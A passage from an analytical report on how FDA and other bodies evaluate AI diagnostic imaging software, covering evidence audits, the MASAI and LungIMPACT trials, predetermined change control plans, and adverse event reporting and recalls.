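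Public information about authorised devices is sparse in Japan as well as in the United States. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that, of 20 products authorised in Japan, none had complete details of age, sex and ethnicity for its standalone test, and 16 gave only the number of cases.

*Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, August 2026) is a broader audit that checked FDA summaries from 2021 to 2025 against six principles of trustworthy AI drawn up by an international consortium. A program first searched 1,105 summaries for words such as "bias", "robustness" and "usability", and seven researchers then judged whether each mention amounted to real evidence.

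The analysis covered 519 summaries, after excluding 586 that had no relevant evidence. Of the 519, 57.6% had evidence of robustness, such as repeat scans giving the same result, and 33.5% had evidence from several sites, scanners or outside datasets. A quarter (25.0%) had evidence on fairness, typically results by subgroup. Evidence of traceability, such as audit logs, appeared in 8.3%, and evidence of explainability, such as a heat map of the regions behind a result, appeared in 3.5%. No summary covered all six principles, and 24.7% covered none.

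The exclusions make these percentages hard to interpret. If the 586 excluded summaries had nothing relevant, the share with evidence on fairness falls from 25% to about 12% of all summaries screened. But some may have been relevant, because a maker can report accuracy for men and women without using any of the search words. The researchers checked some summaries by hand for this reason. The six principles are a consortium's recommendations, and FDA does not require makers to cover each of them in a public summary, so a low score reflects disclosure more than device safety.

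### What a blank in the record means

The FDA may hold unpublished evidence, as Windecker and colleagues acknowledge, so a test result missing from an audit does not prove that the manufacturer skipped the test. The special controls require performance testing for software designed to detect disease.

Some devices have little need for a clinical study. Windecker and colleagues give the example of software that generates worklists and links scans in a hospital's image archive. Other devices on the list are updates of products that their makers have already tested. In the orthopaedic audit, four of the seven devices that went through a special 510(k), a shorter review for changes to a maker's own device, had no clinical testing, compared with 12 of the 61 that went through a conventional 510(k). So it would be wrong to conclude that a quarter of AI diagnostic products reached the market without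 anyone trying them on patient data.

That reply is sound as far as accuracy goes, but it does not help a radiologist who has to choose between two products without seeing the unpublished results. Missing evidence may also be a warning sign. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found more recalls among devices without a reported clinical study.

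FDA's files probably contain many accuracy tests that outsiders have never seen, but few trials that measured patient outcomes. A 510(k) does not normally require outcome data, and a chain of predicate devices can go back many years without anyone having measured outcomes. A company with a trial showing that its software saves lives would also have strong commercial reasons to publish it.

### Why accuracy is not the same as benefit

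A correct alert helps a patient only if a clinician notices it, believes it and acts differently because of it. The hospital must then act in time, and earlier treatment must work better than later treatment. A standalone test covers none of these steps, and a reader study covers them only up to the clinician's decision.

Finding more disease does not always benefit patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a 685-patient trial of software that points out polyps during colonoscopy. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients when they used the software and in 40.4% when they did not. The extra adenomas were mostly smaller than 10 mm, and few growths of that size become dangerous. Neither this trial nor a similar one with 1,058 patients measured how many people later developed bowel cancer or died of it.

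Using AI software can also change how clinicians work without it. Sánchez cites a before-and-after study in which doctors' adenoma detection rate in unassisted colonoscopies fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI became routine. Something else may have changed over the same period, so the fall is only weak evidence that doctors lost skill. Accuracy tests before authorisation could not have detected such a loss.

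### MASAI: a trial with 106,000 women

The best outcome evidence for an authorised diagnostic product comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial of Transpara, which is made by ScreenPoint Medical. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* confirms that Transpara has FDA authorisation and the CE mark that devices need for sale in the European Union. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening or screening with the software.

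In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, the software first scored each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The trial therefore tested both an algorithm and a new way of organising the work.

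In an earlier analysis of the trial, cited by Sánchez, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under ordinary screening, and cut the reading workload by 44%. But these results did not show whether dropping the second reader had caused other cancers to be missed.

The final results, published in January 2026, address this by counting interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, so a rise would have been serious. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report these figures:

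| | With AI | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main aim was to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse than standard screening, meaning that its interval-cancer rate was less than 20% higher. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.20, so the trial narrowly succeeded. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12% fewer of them, 82 instead of 93, but a difference of 11 cases among 106,000 women could easily be chance (p = 0.41).

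The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it does not show how many women benefited. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI, that is 6.4 out of 7.95 per 1,000 women, or 80.5%. Most of the rise comes from the extra cancers found at screening, about 1.4 per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would probably have come to light at a later screening round, or never. Both kinds raise sensitivity, but finding the first kind early may save lives, while finding the second, called overdiagnosis, exposes women to treatment they did not need.

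MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, so nobody knows yet how many of the extra cancers were overdiagnosed or how many deaths finding them will prevent. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the Barcelona breast imaging specialist Ignacio Miranda Gómez says that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with fairly experienced radiologists and no data on ethnicity. In the United States one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so there is usually no second reading for AI to replace.

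The result is still strong for Sweden. Radiologists did far less reading, found more cancers, raised no more false alarms and did not miss noticeably more cancers. Many Swedish regions have already begun to use the method.

### LungIMPACT: faster reports, no faster diagnosis

A trial of similar size in England had a very different result. It used qXR, CE-marked software from the Indian company Qure.ai that looks for abnormalities on chest X-rays. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 X-rays that family doctors and other primary care staff had requested at five National Health Service (NHS) trusts.

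The researchers randomised days rather than patients. The software moved suspicious X-rays up the reporting queue on some days and not on others. Staff could see its marks on the images every day, so the trial measured only the effect of the changed order.

| Median time from X-ray | Prioritisation on | Prioritisation off |
|---|---|---|
| To the X-ray report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
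| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To the start of treatment | 76 days | 73 days |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. Cancer stage at diagnosis did not differ either. With 558 cancers, the trial was large enough to detect a ten-day reduction in the time to diagnosis, so a major benefit is unlikely.

Woznitza gives this explanation in UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*: "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next". English guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but only 477 patients in the study had one that soon. In an earlier and much smaller study, radiographers reported X-rays on the spot, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. The faster reporting helped because the hospital had arranged for patients to go straight to CT.

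This matters for triage software, which makers can test by measuring how soon a clinician reviews an urgent image. The software in LungIMPACT shortened a closely related time by 13 hours, with no measurable benefit to patients. The finding may not apply to a brain bleed or a stroke, where a 13-hour difference can determine whether a patient survives. The trial also cannot show whether having the software is better than not having it, since both groups had it.

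In 53 of the 558 cancers, the software had marked the X-ray as abnormal but the human reader had reported it as normal. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, and some might have been diagnosed earlier if the reader had followed the software. But following it every time would have led to many unnecessary follow-ups. Experts reviewed 26,505 X-rays on which the software and the report disagreed, and found nothing that needed action in 21,511 (81%).

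### Whether to require outcome trials

Lunde compares AI devices with drugs, which normally need large randomised trials before sale, and argues that AI should also have to prove its benefit before widespread use. The proposal has three stages:

- before clearance, a test on diverse stored data, with the patients' demographics reported
- around the time of clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 patients in ordinary clinical work
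- after clearance, a trial at several centres with at least 2,000 patients and an endpoint such as death, illness or quality of life.

The paper also recommends that FDA require companies to register prospective trials before clearance. Its main argument is that a company that already has clearance gains little from an expensive trial that might fail, because investors value a start-up largely for its FDA clearance and insurers' coverage does not depend on outcome evidence.

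Regulators have long judged diagnostic devices on accuracy. The usual justification is that if earlier trials have shown that treating a disease early works, a test that finds it early should help too, and nobody needs to prove the treatment's value again for each new test. IDx-DR's trial, for example, had accuracy targets because doctors already knew that treating diabetic retinopathy protects sight. This reasoning depends on patients getting the treatment, which a maker could check fairly cheaply by counting how many people with a positive result see a specialist. It is less convincing when the software finds milder or smaller disease than the treatment trials included, as may be the case in MASAI and the colonoscopy studies.

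A more practical objection is the size of the trials needed. A screening trial with 2,000 women, Lunde's minimum, would be expected to find about three interval cancers in total. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in interval cancers from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000. Few makers could run such a trial for one product, let alone for each of the 335 devices that FDA authorised in 2025. Trials are much more feasible where bad outcomes are common, as in stroke.

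Critics of outcome trials also argue that the software will have changed by the time the results arrive, and Lunde accepts that this can happen. MASAI took almost five years from the first participant to the final results, and tested version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7 with version 2.1. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to about the same share of interval cancers (44.5% and 45.0%).

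The MASAI and LungIMPACT findings can still apply to newer versions of the software, because both trials mostly tested a way of using it. Nothing in that comparison suggests that women screened with version 2.1 would do worse than those in MASAI. The LungIMPACT findings are even more likely to apply, because the delay came from waits for CT appointments and clinic slots, which a more accurate algorithm would not shorten.

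So there are strong objections to requiring an outcome trial for every device before authorisation, but they are much weaker when applied to one good trial for each important use. Such a trial need not be slow. The LungIMPACT team finished recruitment and follow-up in just under two years by randomising days and using records that hospitals already kept. Bodies other than the regulator could also insist on a trial. Lunde suggests that insurers could tie payment to proven benefit. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use, had already declined to recommend AI for reading chest X-rays because the evidence was insufficient, even though hospitals could legally buy some of the products. It named LungIMPACT as the only study that might answer the important clinical questions.

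## Changing a model after authorisation

After FDA authorises diagnostic software, the maker usually keeps changing it: fixing faults, adding support for new scanners and retraining the model on more scans. Before each release, the maker has to work out whether the changes need FDA review.

### The default rules

A maker whose device has 510(k) clearance needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or that greatly alters the intended use. The rule for PMA devices is broader, and requires a PMA supplement, an application to amend the approval, for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out both rules. Other changes don't need FDA's permission, but the maker must document them in its quality system and, for a PMA device,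 list them in its periodic reports to FDA.

The manufacturer first decides whether a change needs a new 510(k). Suppose a company sells software that reads chest CT scans and marks lung nodules, which are small round spots that are occasionally early cancers. If the company moves a button on the screen, it can simply record the change. If it lowers the score at which the software marks a spot, sensitivity and the number of false marks will both change, so it almost certainly needs a new 510(k).

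These rules are poorly suited to retraining. The Congressional Research Service explains that FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use. A programmer who corrects a faulty measurement can usually tell which results will change. Retraining adjusts the numbers that determine all of the model's outputs, so any result may change, and the maker has to test the model to find out which ones did.

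Suppose the company tests its nodule software on 500 patients with one nodule each. The old version finds 425 nodules (85%) and the retrained version finds 445 (89%). But the retrained version may have found 35 nodules that the old one missed and missed 15 that the old one found. If most of those 15 are faint, a radiologist who relied on the software for faint nodules is worse off. A retrained model therefore needs a new test, and under the default rules it will often also need a new 510(k).

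This is a large part of why nearly all authorised models are locked, meaning that they give the same output for the same input until the maker releases a new version. A model that adjusted itself in a hospital would soon differ from the one FDA reviewed. The maker can still retrain a locked model on new scans, but it tests the result before customers get it. Locking also helps hospitals, because their checks on the software still apply until the next release.

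### Permission in advance

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a manufacturer get some changes authorised in advance. FDA proposed the idea in a 2019 discussion paper and accepted a plan in February 2020 for Caption Guidance, software that helps users take ultrasound images of the heart. Congress put PCCPs into law on 29 December 2022, as section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

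Under *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4* of the U.S. Code, a maker needs no PMA supplement or new 510(k) for a change consistent with its authorised plan. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company can't get an inadequate device authorised by promising to improve it. A 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate after the changes. FDA may set performance requirements for the changes and require the maker to use particular labelling and give notice if the device stops working as intended.

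FDA reviews the plan together with the device, in a PMA, a De Novo request or an ordinary 510(k). A maker can't create a plan through the shorter special 510(k) but may be able to amend one that way (Baumhardt, 2025, *Small Change*). If FDA and the maker can't resolve problems with the plan, FDA may authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan (Al-Faruque, 2024, *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control*).

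FDA issued the guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same three parts in the reissued version.

**Description of modifications.** The maker lists a limited number of specific changes and the reasons for them. It says how often it expects to release updates, whether they will be automatic or manual, and whether every customer will get the same version. FDA considers three kinds of change potentially suitable: better accuracy through retraining, new sources of input such as another scanner, and some changes in use, such as better performance for a subgroup of the patients already covered.

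**Modification protocol.** This part sets out how the maker will carry out each change, in four steps:

- Data: where new scans will come from, how experts will establish the correct answers, and how the maker will keep test scans away from the developers.
- Retraining: which parts of the model may change, and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data.
- Testing: the study design, the statistics and the pass mark for each change. The maker compares the new version with both the original device and the latest version.
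- Rollout: how customers will get the update and learn about it, how the maker will monitor it, and, where relevant, how to return to the previous version.

In the **impact assessment**, the maker sets out the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of unintended bias, and explains how the planned tests control those risks. It also has to consider how the changes affect one another and what they do together. For example, supporting new scanners and retraining the model might each be harmless alone, but the retrained model may handle images from the new scanners badly.

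### Three changes to a lung-nodule detector

Suppose the nodule software is a CADe product with a 510(k) and a PCCP. In its original test, it found 85% of nodules and made an average of 1.5 false marks per scan. The plan might cover two changes as follows.

| | Retraining on new data | Adding a scanner maker |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Scans from 500 patients with a nodule and 500 without, from hospitals that supplied no training data | The same numbers of scans from the new maker's machines |
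| Retraining | New internal numbers, same model design | None |
| Pass mark | At least 441 of 500 nodules found, and no more than 1.5 false marks per scan | Sensitivity clearly less than 5 percentage points below that on existing scanners, and no more than 1.5 false marks per scan |
| Rollout | Same version for every customer, with new accuracy figures | New scanner added to the list of compatible equipment |

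**Retraining on new data.** The figure of 441 (88.2%) is the smallest result whose entire 95% Wilson interval lies above the original 85%. The retrained version scored 445, so it passes if it also makes no more than 1.5 false marks per scan. The company should also run the original version on the same scans, because easier scans would raise any version's score. If everything passes, the company updates the label, tells its customers, records the results and releases the new version without filing a new 510(k).

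*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the maker of Fibresolve retrained the software under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Fibresolve helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient could appear in both the training and test data, and the maker checked that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the old one in subgroups.

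**Adding a scanner maker.** FDA gives a similar example, in which software that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays is extended to more X-ray machines. Sample size matters when testing such a change. If nodule-detection software truly finds 89% of nodules on every scanner, comparing 500 nodules from the new machines with 500 from the old ones gives a margin of error of about 3.9 percentage points. With 100 from the new machines, the margin is about 6.7 points, so even identical detection rates would not rule out a 5-point drop.

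The plan also has to describe the scanners it covers. In another of FDA's examples, a maker of skin-lesion software could add smartphones whose cameras met the plan's minimum specifications, but needed a new submission to use a heat-sensing camera that the plan didn't mention. The nodule company would probably also need a new submission to add a new kind of CT detector if its plan covered only conventional ones.

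**Adding a second disease.** Suppose the company trains the software to mark emphysema, permanent damage to the lung's air sacs, on the same scans. The intended use is still to help radiologists detect findings, but the indications for use change. FDA describes an almost identical case, in which the feeding-tube company uses its existing images to train a model that finds collapsed lungs. The new function is as sensitive and specific as the old one, but the company still needs a new submission because the plan did not include that change.

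The company normally could not have solved this by listing emphysema in its plan from the start. FDA says planned changes should generally stay within the device's indications for use, because it is hard to judge in advance whether a device will remain safe and effective for new indications. Emphysema would need its own reference standard, pass mark and reader study.

FDA allows some exceptions. It may accept a change to the indications that names an additional piece of equipment, which matters for a product like IDx-DR, whose indications name one camera. The law firm Ropes & Gray considers this slightly softer than FDA's earlier draft.

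### When a change fails its test

If the retrained nodule software finds only 436 of the 500 nodules (87.2%), it has probably improved, but it has missed the pass mark. The plan must say that the company will then record the failure and not release the change. The company can keep selling the existing version, and it can also file a new 510(k) and argue that the improvement is good enough.

FDA allows a repeat test if the maker finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the specifics of the plan. A batch of corrupted image files might qualify. Without this limit, a maker could repeat the test until a version passed by chance. A version with a one in five chance of passing each time would pass at least once in three independent attempts about half the time.

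The maker also has to use the planned method. In one of FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan lists this change, but the company has to use a different reference standard from the one it had promised, so it needs a new submission. If a company releases a significant change without following its plan, the device generally counts as adulterated and misbranded, and FDA can seek to seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

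### Labels, versions and predicates

The label should tell users that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised PCCP, so that they know updates may change how it performs. FDA recommends that after an update the maker describe the change, the data supporting it and the device's current accuracy. The label should not describe planned changes until the maker has made them. If a device carries a unique device identifier (a code used to track it), each new version needs a new identifier.

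The plan has a title and version number, which FDA cites in the authorisation letter. Changing the plan generally requires another submission. If the maker later files a 510(k) for some other change, the maker has to summarise the updates made under the plan, but FDA does not intend to review again whether they were adequate.

A competitor that wants to use the nodule software as a predicate must compare its product with the version FDA cleared, which found 85% of nodules, even if customers now use a version that finds 89%. Once FDA clears a later 510(k) that includes the improvement, the improved version can also be a predicate. This rule prevents versions that FDA has never examined from becoming predicates, but it also means that improvements made under a plan do not raise the standard for competitors until FDA clears them in a later 510(k).

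### How many devices have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, counted PCCPs across all specialties. Of the 794 AI devices they identified as authorised from 2023 to 2025, 43 (5.4%) had a PCCP, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology AI devices cleared with a plan by the end of 2025. FDA cleared 22 of them in 2025, the first full year after the final guidance, so use is growing. It is still low, since FDA authorised 335 AI devices in all specialties that year. Most of the planned changes involved retraining, compatibility with more equipment, or improvements to the algorithm. These resemble the two changes in the nodule plan.

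Even counting the plans is difficult. For nine of the 34 devices, FDA's database and the device's public summary conflicted on whether the device had a PCCP, and the researchers had to resolve each case manually.

### Whether the plans are too narrow

Dabek and colleagues call the low use of these plans a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices. They found that makers with different levels of experience had got plans authorised, but they could not identify what was stopping the others.

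Ropes & Gray suggests some reasons. A plan takes a lot of work before the device is on sale, and it is unclear how many changes FDA will accept. FDA also tells makers to ask for individual feedback on difficult points, so different companies could get different answers. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* suggests that many makers may wait and see.

Replying to a question from Quinn on Elsmar, an online forum, an anonymous poster made this complaint more bluntly. The poster wrote that most colleagues they had spoken to gave up on their plans after FDA kept cutting them down, and chose to file a special 510(k) for the update instead. The account is second-hand, but the choice it describes is plausible, because a special 510(k) covers a change the company has already made, whereas a PCCP requires the company to predict what it will want to change and how well the result will perform.

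FDA also expects a maker with a PCCP to produce the same evidence that it would otherwise have submitted, and to keep it on file. The maker avoids the filing and the wait for a decision, but still has to collect scans, pay experts and run the tests. A PCCP is therefore worthwhile for a company that retrains every few months, but much less so for one that releases a major update every three years.

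FDA replies that the plans are optional. RAPS's *Experts* gives no figures, but it reports that Kathryn Drzewiecki, who leads digital health policy at FDA's device centre, thinks the plans can reduce the need for supplemental applications. Some makers may have no use for a plan, so the low uptake does not prove that the plans are badly designed. The current scope seems about right for retraining and new scanners. It does little for companies that mainly want their software to cover more diseases, as Harrison.ai complained, but a broader plan would mean asking FDA to authorise a use before anyone had tested the software for it.

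### Small losses that add up

A series of updates could make a device worse even if each update passed its test, much as small losses can add up along a chain of predicates. Comparing each new version only with the previous one would not reveal this, so the maker also needs to compare it with the original device.

FDA's guidance deals with this fairly well, since it asks for both comparisons and for an assessment of all the changes together. But overall sensitivity can stay level while accuracy falls in a small group. If each update detected 15 more large nodules but missed 15 more faint ones, both comparisons would show no change in overall sensitivity. The manufacturer would notice the problem only if it reported results for faint nodules separately and had enough of them in the test set.

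Another weakness is that FDA judges the method in advance and does not normally see the result before release. It relies on the maker's quality system to ensure the tests are done as promised. FDA must refuse a plan in a PMA if the maker's manufacturing controls do not meet the rules, and it can withhold a 510(k) clearance if failures in the quality system are likely to create a serious health risk. These powers are more useful against a careless company than against an honest one whose test set was too small to reveal a loss of performance.

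### What outsiders can see

FDA recommends that the public summary describe the planned changes, the tests, the performance requirements and how users will hear about updates. Of the plans Dabek and colleagues examined, 90% had a public list of changes, 83% a protocol, 74% a plan for notifying users and 72% an impact assessment.

The radiology review scored public summaries from 0 to 8 for how fully they documented the plan and its tests. The average was 5, and at least one device scored 0. No summary described continuous performance monitoring or how large a drift in performance would trigger retraining. The review recommends that FDA make standard public reporting of such controls a condition of authorising a plan.

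As with other public summaries, the full plan may contain information that the summary leaves out. Makers can also withhold trade secrets, which may include the exact composition of a training set. There seems to be less reason to keep a pass mark secret. If a hospital knows that the nodule software must find at least 441 of 500 nodules after retraining, it can judge whether that is good enough, and a competitor learns very little from the figure.

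### Which version a hospital is running

Hospitals may not know when their software has changed. Among the devices with a plan for notifying users, 70% used changes to the label or instructions, 33% used messages in the software itself, 30% used direct correspondence and 18% used release notes. Just over half used at least two methods. A label change alone is weak notice, because a radiologist who learned to use the software a year ago is unlikely to reread the instructions.

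This matters especially for nodules, because radiologists judge them partly by whether they are new or growing. Suppose the software marks a nodule this year that it did not mark on last year's scan. The nodule may be new, or the updated software may be better at finding it. The radiologist can check the old scan, but is more likely to suspect that the update explains the difference if the result shows which version produced it. FDA suggests that makers consider how to display the version alongside the output, and whether to rerun old scans through a new model, but it requires neither in every plan.

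A plan may also allow local updates, in which the maker adapts the model to a particular hospital. Two hospitals could then use the same product on the same scan and get different results. FDA therefore says the label should reflect the available versions, including site-specific changes. That is sufficient if staff read the label and record the version with each result. Otherwise, a hospital investigating a missed cancer may not be able to tell which version of the model analysed the scan.

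### Models that keep learning in use

A continuously learning model updates itself as it processes new patients, rather than only when its maker releases a new version. No regulator appears to have authorised a diagnostic device that works this way. FDA's guidance says only that the agency "will consider" predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) with automatic updates, and recommends that makers set firm limits on what the software may change and discuss the idea with FDA early. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that a PCCP is not blanket permission for autonomous learning. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act requires no new assessment for changes the provider defined at the first one, but that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

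A maker could automate much of the process without letting the model change freely. Software could retrain the model each month, run a fixed test and release the new version only if it passed. That would be closer to making frequent updates under a PCCP than to learning from every patient. The test would still need fresh cases with reliable answers, which are slow to collect. A hospital that confirmed 50 nodules a year could not measure sensitivity precisely enough to show whether the latest update had helped.

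A model that learns from routine work also learns the mistakes made in that work. Suppose 100 patients have a nodule. The software marks 85, and the radiologist finds ten of the other 15. If the software treats the radiologist's reports as the correct answers, it learns from the ten nodules the radiologist found, but it also learns that the remaining five scans are healthy. Nobody would discover the error until those patients had another scan or became ill, and by then the model might have updated itself many times.

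## Adverse event reports and recalls

Once a device is on sale, FDA depends mostly on others to report faults. Makers, importers and hospitals must report certain events, while doctors and patients can choose to. FDA's *Medical Device Reporting* puts the total at more than two million reports a year for all devices.

### From complaint to report

The reporting process usually starts with a complaint, which FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* defines as any written, electronic or spoken claim that a device already released is deficient in its safety, performance or another quality. For example, a radiologist makes a complaint by telling a sales representative that the software keeps missing obvious nodules. The manufacturer must keep a file of complaints and assess whether each one requires a report to FDA.

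The Quality Management System Regulation, which adopts the international standard ISO 13485, has governed complaint handling since 2 February 2026. The new rules differ little in substance from the old ones. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* notes that even makers exempt from its production rules must keep complaint files.

The deadlines below run from the day the organisation becomes aware of the event.

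| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Maker | Events that call for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public, or that FDA has asked about in writing | FDA | 5 working days |
| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and the maker | 30 calendar days |
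| Importer | Malfunctions of the same kind | The maker | 30 calendar days |
| Hospital or clinic | Deaths | FDA and the maker | 10 working days |
| Hospital or clinic | Serious injuries | The maker, or FDA if the maker is unknown | 10 working days |

Hospitals also send FDA a yearly summary of their reports. They are not required to report malfunctions, and doctors' offices are not required to report anything.

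FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016) defines the key terms broadly. A serious injury is one that threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. A device counts as having contributed to an injury if it may have been a factor, including through poor design, unclear labelling or user error. Indirect harm from a failed diagnostic device also counts. A malfunction is a failure to perform as intended or to meet specifications, which include every claim on the label. A manufacturer is considered aware of an event as soon as any of its employees is.

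### Corrections, recalls and ordered studies

A maker that corrects a fault in devices already sold, usually through an update if the device is software, may also have to report the correction to FDA. eCFR's *Reports of corrections and removals* requires the report within 10 working days of starting the work if the aim is to reduce a risk to health, or to remedy a breach of the law that may pose such a risk.

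Makers do not have to report changes that only improve performance. If nodule-detection software skips every fifth slice of scans from one model of CT scanner, a patch that fixes this is a correction, and the maker must report it. If the maker retrains the software and sensitivity rises from 85% to 89%, it will probably call the update an improvement, although in both cases the old version missed tumours that the new one finds.

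A recall is the correction or removal of a product that FDA considers in violation of the law. Hospitals can often keep using a recalled program once they have installed the fix. FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* describes three classes of recall. In class I, the product has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. In class II, the likely harm is temporary or reversible, or the chance of serious harm is remote. In class III, harm is unlikely, and the maker only has to keep a record. This numbering is the reverse of the one for device risk, in which class III is the highest.

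Makers start almost all recalls themselves. If a maker will not act and serious harm or death is reasonably probable, FDA can order it to stop distributing the device and to tell users to stop using it. The agency can later extend the order to a full recall.

FDA can also order a study of a device already on the market, under section 522 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. This power covers class II and III devices whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, along with some implants, some life-supporting devices and devices with significant use in children. The maker has 30 days to submit a study plan. Stroke-detection software could plausibly qualify, and a study would show how often it misses strokes, which individual reports cannot.

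### One missed tumour

Suppose a woman has a chest CT. The hospital's software finds 85% of lung nodules but does not mark a small tumour in her left lung. The radiologist sees no mark and nothing suspicious, and reports the scan as normal. A year later she starts coughing blood, and doctors at another hospital find lung cancer that has spread.

On the day of the scan, nobody knows that the software has missed anything, so there is nothing to report and no deadline starts.

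If software misses a cancer on a scan and doctors find it a year later, they will be busy treating it and may not ask for the old scan. Even if they do, the radiologist's report may not mention that software analysed it. A doctor in private practice who did link the missed cancer to the software would still have no duty to report it.

If the first hospital hears about the diagnosis and looks at the scan again, it may find that the tumour is visible in hindsight. Staff will probably treat this as the radiologist's error, since the software's label makes the radiologist responsible for reading the whole scan. The hospital must report the injury only if it suspects that the software contributed, and it could reasonably decide that the radiologist would have missed the tumour even without the software. If it regards the missing mark as only a malfunction, it does not have to report that to anyone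 either.

If the hospital complains to the maker anyway, the maker has to investigate. It may have to report the injury even if the software performed as claimed, for example by missing 15 nodules in 100 when the label gives a sensitivity of 85%. FDA says that a device can contribute to a serious injury while working properly, and that makers must report harm even if the label warned of it. However, the maker does not have to report if a qualified person, such as a physician, reasonably concludes that the device did not cause or contribute to the injury. The physician might decide, for instance, that the cancer had already spread by the time of the first scan. The maker then records the reasoning in its own files, where FDA would normally see it only during an inspection.

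On a plain reading of the guidance, the maker should probably report this case, because the software may have contributed to a late diagnosis. But everyone involved has a defensible reason not to report it.

Even when reports are filed, FDA could learn little from them about whether the software was getting worse. Suppose that each year hospitals use it on 10,000 patients who have nodules. At 85% sensitivity it misses 1,500 of them, and if one miss in 100 leads to a report, FDA receives 15. If sensitivity fell to 80%, the software would miss 2,000 and FDA would receive about 20 reports. A count of this size typically varies by about four in either direction by chance, so FDA could not reliably detect the fall. It would also receive about 20 reports if sensitivity stayed at 85% and hospitals used the software on a third more patients with nodules.

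### What the adverse event database contains

The FDA publishes adverse event reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) links 823 AI devices with 510(k) clearance to 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023.

Few of the reports concern software that reads scans. The largest group, 319, is about a bioMérieux laboratory system that identifies microbes by mass spectrometry, and most of these describe a microbe that the system misidentified. Another 275 concern Dario's blood glucose monitor and mainly describe wrong readings. These two products account for 63% of the total. HeartFlow, which analyses the heart's arteries on CT scans, is third with 101 reports. Only two reports carry QAS, the widely used product code for stroke triage software.

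The paper states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but this is hard to reconcile with its own table, where the four largest product codes account for 776 reports (82%). The reports are highly concentrated on either figure. The paper also concludes that they are more concentrated than reports on other devices, for which it gives a share of about 85%, but the 82% in its table does not support that.

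Manufacturers classified 857 of the reports (91%) as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. Both people who died used the Dario monitor, and neither family's account suggested that the device was the cause. None of the reports gives the place where the event happened, 32% have no date, and 73% do not show whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general.

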